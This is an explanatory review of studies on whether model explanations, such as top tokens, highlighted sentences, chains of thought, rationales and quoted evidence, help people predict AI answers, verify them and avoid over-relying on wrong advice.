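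For some explanations, the researchers altered parts of the passage to find the sentence or token that most influenced the answer. They then put it into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the percentage-point gain in correct predictions.

| Explanation of the original answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
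| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

For Llama, chains of thought corrected 332 of GPT-5 mini's predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong, while top tokens corrected 58 and made 62 wrong. One example shows why a top token helps so little. Asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf". The top token, "Arthur", only repeats part of that answer, whereas the top sentence describes what Woolf invented and when.

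### Does the gain come from the model or the passage?

A chain of thought could help GPT-5 mini predict a model's answer because it shows how that particular model reads and reasons, or because it contains facts about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answer. Hong and Roth separated these possibilities by giving GPT-5 mini one model's chain and asking it to predict another model's answer.

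| Model whose answers GPT-5 mini predicted | Gain from its own chain | Gain from the other models' chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

Llama's chains raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. That gap also reflects differences between the predicted models, since gains were smaller for Mistral's answers whichever chain GPT-5 mini received. For each predicted model, its own chain beat a borrowed one by only 0.4 to 5.0 points, so a borrowed chain gave about four-fifths or more of the gain from the model's own chain. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part is specific to the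 model.

The test design may exaggerate the benefit of this information. Hong and Roth's printed prompts for GPT-5 mini include the questions, the original answer and the explanation, but not the passage. If they used these prompts as printed, an explanation that quotes the passage could simply help GPT-5 mini answer the follow-up question.

Even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised accuracy for Llama by about 4.5 points. Rewording the top evidence removed most of its benefit, perhaps because the shorter version left out facts. In the Woolf example, the reworded explanation omits his method for reducing heating and cooling in the engine, and a follow-up question might well be about that method.

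In the published example of a helpful chain, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the chain, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which comes close to answering the question. GPT-5 mini then changes its prediction from a date to "no answer", which is what the model it was predicting gave.

The gain from top sentences also depends on the predictor. For the Llama explanations, it fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini. The gain from chains of thought was still 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1, so their advantage is much more reliable.

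Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, using either answers alone or answers with explanations. They gave the smaller model the passage during testing, so it didn't need an explanation to supply the facts. Adding Llama's chains to the training data raised the smaller model's agreement with Llama's answers by 15.3 points, while adding top sentences lowered it by 1.0 point. For Mistral, chains raised agreement by only 3.3 points, less than the 4.3 from rationales written after the answer. Chains can therefore help even when the passage is available, but how much they help varies greatly between models. Part of the benefit may again come from better reading in general rather than from learning how the imitated model answers.

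Single-word explanations did little to help either students or GPT-5 mini predict decisions in the experiments. Hong and Roth leave open whether chains of thought would help people as much as they helped GPT-5 mini. A future test with people should include explanations taken from another model. If these help as much as explanations from the model being predicted, readers have learned about the question rather than about that model.

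### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers test whether explanations help people check answers by having them make decisions with a model's advice and counting how often they follow it when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance. Overall accuracy can rise even when people over-rely on the model, because the model may be better at the task than they are. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time. With the model's advice and highlights, they were right 74.6% of the time, still less than the model's 87.0% on its own. The highlights may have helped people spot fakes, or only persuaded them to follow the model more often.

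In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) cite this study and others like it. For their own experiments, they chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. The model was right on 84% of the 50 beer reviews, 84% of the 50 book reviews and 65% of the 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

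Some participants worked alone, and others saw the model's recommendation and confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers. For the law-school questions, the researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations, so they wrote rationales of one or two sentences based on a preparation book. The book explained only the correct options, so they also wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same style.

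On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the model alone. Adding highlights for the recommended label gave 88%, not a significant difference. On the law-school questions, recommendations with confidence scores raised people's accuracy by 20.1% in relative terms, and adding rationales again made no significant difference.

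These averages hide two opposite effects. Explanations for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right. On beer reviews and law-school questions, they made people less accurate when it was wrong. For a model that is right 84% of the time, a gain of 2 points on its right answers cancels a loss of 10.5 points on its wrong ones:

0.84 × 2 = 0.16 × 10.5 = 1.68

An unchanged average can therefore hide a large increase in over-reliance. Book reviews were an exception, since highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes on these reviews obvious, and so learned to rely on it less.

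The researchers also tried to reduce over-reliance by highlighting evidence for the other label. In one book review, the model wrongly recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence. If the display had marked only the most positive sentence, readers could have missed the negative ending. Showing evidence for both labels when the model was unsure made people agree with its uncertain answers less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their decisions didn't significantly improve.

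Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the model's reasoning. The researchers classified a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them for checking. Others used the highlights to read faster. Hardly anyone described checking the law-school answers, perhaps because checking an argument takes more effort in that task.

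### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their main example, a model predicts that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the person must trust the model or solve the maze. If the model draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

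They compare this with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

Checking the path drawn through the maze can't always show whether the model's answer is right. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer "yes" may still be right because another path may exist. If the model answers "no", no single path can prove it.

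Most highlights don't meet this standard. Marking "superb" in a film review points to evidence, but a reader needs the rest of the review to know whether it is positive overall. Highlights can work for factual questions about a trusted text. For example, highlighting the sentence about Arthur Woolf lets a reader confirm who patented the engine, though highlighting only the token "Arthur" doesn't.

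To support the argument, Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier studies by whether, in their judgment, the explanations let people verify the model's answer. People working with the model did better than either alone in all five results where the explanations allowed this, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better than either alone without explanations. Two of the three are the review and law-school results from Bansal and colleagues.

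The evidence doesn't support such a sharp split. Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allow verification, and their table has only two categories even though they treat verifiability as a matter of degree. The tasks also differ in more than their explanations. A person can confirm the answer to a maze or trivia question, but nobody can confirm at the time of a decision whether a defendant will reoffend.

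They also claim that faithfulness is largely irrelevant for this purpose. The maze example supports this, because a valid path proves the answer even if the model found it by luck or copied it. They limit the claim to decisions about single cases. Someone who wants to find a model's faults or predict its behaviour on new inputs still needs to know what it relied on.

### The cost of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide not to. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the costs and benefits of doing the task themselves against those of relying on the AI. A simplified version of this idea is that checking is worthwhile if

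p × L > c

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the person's estimate of the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss from accepting a wrong answer, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose someone thinks a maze answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost them £1. Checking is then worth up to £0.20 to them. If solving the maze takes effort they value at £0.30, they will accept the answer without checking. If a drawn path reduces that effort to £0.05, they will check.

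An explanation can also lower p, the chance of error as the person sees it. If a fluent argument convinces the same person that this chance is only 4%, checking is worth 4 pence to them, and they won't spend even 5 pence on it. So explanations can reduce over-reliance by making an answer easier to check, or increase it by making the answer seem safe. The law-school rationales plausibly increased it. People had another argument to read but still had to compare the options, and the rationale for a wrong option was written to be as convincing as the one for the right option.

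Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment offered all affected over-reliance. The fifth study measured how much people valued different explanations, and the results again fitted the account. Mazes suit this kind of experiment because researchers can make checking harder or easier while keeping the answer clear. Researchers can't separate the two as cleanly in most language tasks, so the account is better established for mazes than for film reviews or legal arguments.

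### Rationales with facts that readers can't check

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether free-text rationales help people without special expertise answer questions that depend on outside knowledge. Five people answered each question, read a model's rationale and answered again, and the researchers took the majority answer before and after reading. The yes/no questions came from the StrategyQA dataset and the science questions from OpenBookQA. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two versions of T5, which are now several generations old.

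| Result | Yes/no questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useful: wrong before the rationale, right after it | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful: wrong after the rationale | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unclear: right both times | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The first row understates how often the rationales helped people who needed help, because people who were already right had nothing to gain. The second row includes both people who started wrong and people whom the rationale misled. So after reading the rationale, people correctly answered at least 34% of the yes/no questions they had first got wrong (17.8 out of at most 52.8). But anyone who changes a wrong answer to a yes/no question gets it right, whatever the reason for the change.

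A rationale can count as useful even when it contains a factual error. One such rationale addresses whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. According to the rationale, the movement "began in the late 1600's" and Capone was born in 1888. People correctly concluded from the rationale that he could have, but the movement's date is wrong by more than two centuries. The rationale gave them no way to check the answer, and the same kind of mistake could as easily have led them to a wrong one.

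A more accurate model didn't necessarily write more useful rationales. On the yes/no questions, the version of T5 trained on the full training set was right 67.0% of the time, but 44.1% of its rationales were not useful. GPT-3 was right 60.0% of the time, and 25.8% of its rationales were not useful. Useful rationales also helped people answer related questions, such as a reworded version of the original or one with the opposite answer. The researchers therefore built an automatic score that rates a rationale by how well it helps another model answer such questions. In tests with people, training with this score produced 2% more useful rationales and 4% fewer misleading ones. These improvements are small, and readers still can't tell which rationales contain a false date.

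### Checking a claim against its evidence

A source gives readers a way to check such facts. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how people use sources and explanations together. They showed 208 crowd workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5 14B and the model's certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could click boxes to open two passages of evidence. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

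One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, written with CLUE, which links phrases that agree or conflict. A third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

| Explanation | Accepted a correct verdict | Accepted a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence | Usefulness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 5.12 |
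| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 4.98 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 4.70 |

64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. Opening a box on the same page takes less effort than visiting another website, so the difference fits the idea that people check more when checking is easier. Warren and colleagues also suggest that people may have taken fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions, so the lower effort may not fully explain the difference.

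Explanations of the verdict and of the uncertainty didn't differ significantly in usefulness, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they accepted the model's advice. The three groups accepted a correct verdict or questioned a wrong one in 68% to 70% of cases. The explanations therefore didn't noticeably improve decisions, but unlike the rationales for law-school questions, they didn't noticeably increase over-reliance either.

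The difference may be that these explanations quoted the evidence. For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, the explanation of the verdict quoted evidence that a windmill on a good site could do so "in three years or less". Readers could open the source passage to confirm the quotation. People with explanations opened less of the evidence but decided about as well as people without them, so the main benefit may have been less reading.

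The explanation of the uncertainty for the same claim was harder to use. According to that explanation, the agreement between the fragment "expended to" and "invested in building" made the model less certain that the claim was false. Some participants in that group called the explanations contradictory and confused. Knowing which phrases influenced the model's certainty doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether windmills generate as much energy as it takes to build them.

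The study supports Fok and Weld only in part. People reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information, as one would expect if they wanted to verify the verdict. But every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it improved their decisions. People also accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though they could open the evidence with one click. The researchers used only eight claims and edited the explanations for consistency, so an ordinary system's explanations might do worse.

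Checking an explanation against a passage also doesn't show whether the passage is reliable. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many still tried to guess where it came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, so a false passage with many numbers could have seemed reliable to them.
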